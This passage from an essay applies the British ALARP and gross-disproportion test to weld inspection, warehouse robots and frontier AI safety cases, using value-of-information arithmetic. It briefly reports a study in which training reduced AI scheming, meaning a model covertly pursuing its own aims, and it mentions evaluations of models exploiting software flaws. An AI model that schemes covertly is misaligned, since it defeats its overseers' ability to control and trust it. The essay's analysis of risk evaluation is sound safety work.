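The first difference is the missing disproportion factor. Suppose a project has 900 sound welds and 100 cracked ones (an invented mix). The hybrid has the lowest expected cost, about £66,000 less than the inspector. But that cost includes £215,000 of expected failures, which a perfect inspector would prevent for an extra £282,000 in inspections and repairs. The ratio of cost to benefit is only 1.3, so if those failures would injure people and the disproportion factor is 2, the operator has to use the inspector.

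Information can also be valuable without making anyone safer. For welds that lack penetration, the operator would begin with the perfect inspector, and further testing could only lead it to switch to the classifier. The £5,107 is therefore a possible saving on inspections, and an operator that declined to spend it on testing would not miss any reduction in risk.

Lastly, the comparison covers only three methods, so it can miss a cheaper one. In the hybrid, the inspector never sees the welds that the classifier passes as undamaged, which include all the most dangerous mistakes. An inspector could check those welds instead. On the paper's figures, this would cost about £3,030 for a weld that lacks penetration and £1,070 for a cracked one, less than any of the three methods. However, it would cost about £410 for a sound weld.

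**Testing the robots.** The same method suggests that the fleet's operator should not test further before buying the sensor. With the logarithmic spread, there is only a 26% chance that the failure rate is low enough to justify refusing the sensor. Perfect information would save the operator £26,000 on average, but it would leave some harm unprevented. If the operator counts that harm three times, in line with the disproportion factor, the information is worth about £10,900. The 900,000 tests would therefore be worth running only if they cost little more than a penny each. If the robots kept working without the sensor in the meantime, a year's delay would also cause about £21,500 of avoidable harm on average.

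For a more expensive measure, testing first can be sensible. Suppose that, instead of the sensor, the operator is considering a £1 million redesign that would also halve the failure rate for ten years. The ratio is 4.7 at the average rate, so the operator may refuse, but it falls to 1 at the top of the range, where the operator has to pay. Perfect information is worth about £196,000 in this case, and the operator could justify refusing the redesign with 90,000 failure-free tests, 60,000 more than it has run. The extra tests would be worth considering at up to about £3 each. Unlike the tests for the sensor, they might lead the operator to adopt a measure it would otherwise refuse, so it might have trouble defending a refusal without them.

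### As confident as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers use the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a safety claim. The fleet has several, such as the unknown failure rate, doubts about the test recordings and the untested sensor. The ALARP test can be extended to these deficits. A duty holder would be as confident as reasonably practicable once closing any remaining gap would cost grossly more than the extra confidence was worth.

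It is hard to decide how much confidence is worth. One approach, value of information, measures its worth by how much it improves decisions. This leaves out the regulator and the workers, who may want evidence even when it would not change the operator's decision. An operator can also gain as much confidence as is reasonably practicable and still not have enough. If it could not afford the tests needed to show that the workers' risk was below the upper limit, it would have to make the fleet safer in some other way or stop using it.

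European regulators face a related question under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate them for serious risks. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out when a regulator may demand an evaluation. The evaluation must provide useful information about the risk, no equally informative evaluation may be less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. The last condition resembles gross disproportion, but they would weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity, which are not factors in the British test.

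Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Their example is a criminal using a model to find unknown flaws in software. An evaluator could first show the model the faulty lines of code. If the model cannot exploit the flaw even then, it is unlikely to do so in realistic conditions. If it succeeds, the evaluator moves to harder and more realistic tests until the risk estimate is reliable enough. They acknowledge that there is not yet an agreed way to measure how much information an evaluation provides or to weigh that information against the burden of the evaluation.

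The fleet's operator could also start with a small test, replaying a few thousand recordings from the darkest aisles. If the detector made several false detections, the operator would have enough reason to buy the sensor. Finding none would be less useful, because a few thousand tests cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The operator can use different rules for different questions. It can reasonably adopt the lower speed immediately, since that is worth its cost at every plausible rate, and then buy the sensor because the average rate justifies it. To check the tolerability limit, the operator can assume the worst about both devices. If the detector fails 1 time in 10,000 and the sensor removes only a tenth of the false detections, each worker's risk at the lower speed is 9 in 10,000 a year, just below the limit. That margin is too small, so the operator should aim its next tests at lowering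 the upper end of the range of plausible failure rates.

### When the possible harm has no upper limit

In the robot example, the harm from one accident had a known value and only the failure rate was uncertain. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases about harms whose severity is also hard to bound, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that risk assessments combine the probability of harm with its severity. If there were even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk might choose to deploy the system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

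If a catastrophe has infinite severity, any measure that lowers its probability has an infinite expected benefit, however small the reduction. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so ALARP would require the developer to adopt every measure with the slightest effect, including not deploying the system. If not deploying also carried a tiny risk of catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful developer would deploy first, the expected harm would be infinite either way and the test would give no result.

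A finite severity makes the calculation possible again. At £2 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of £16 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in a billion would be worth £16 million, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to pay up to £160 million for it. But the benefit would be £16,000 if the reduction was 1 in a trillion, and £16 billion if it was 1 in a million. No test can distinguish between such probabilities, so this range is far wider than the one for the robots. The £2 million is also doubtful here, because analysts use such values for small risks spread over many people. The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

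Feakins and colleagues mention that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could not use this difference as *q*, because it is a change in how often scheming occurred, and most instances of scheming would not end in catastrophe.

On a more generous reading, ALARP helps by replacing the question of whether the expected harm is acceptable with HSE's two questions: what more could the developer do, and why has it not done it? Asking these requires no figure for severity and can expose weak reasoning. In one example, Feakins and colleagues say that a developer cannot completely remove a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons because there is too much training data, so the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds further safeguards. A reviewer applying ALARP would ask whether the developer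 could have removed some of the most dangerous material, since a partial measure can still be reasonably practicable.

These questions are most useful when there is good practice to compare the answers with. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements. Without them, a developer has to decide for itself when it has done enough, and it has a commercial interest in stopping early.

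An upper limit on the probability of catastrophe would constrain that judgement, because the developer would have to meet it before cost came into the argument. HSE treats intolerable risks this way. Khlaaf and Myers West say that society has to agree on such limits before anyone can argue that an AI system is safe enough, and that AI developers have been setting their own. Their argument draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that the technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, the same as HSE's limit for members of the public.

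That figure would be a poor limit for a catastrophe that could kill everyone at once. A 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year would put each person's risk exactly at the limit, but the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. The limit would have to account for how many people could die together, which safety specialists call societal risk. HSE's guidance for chemical sites, written for accidents on a far smaller scale, noted that Britain had adopted only one criterion for societal risk.
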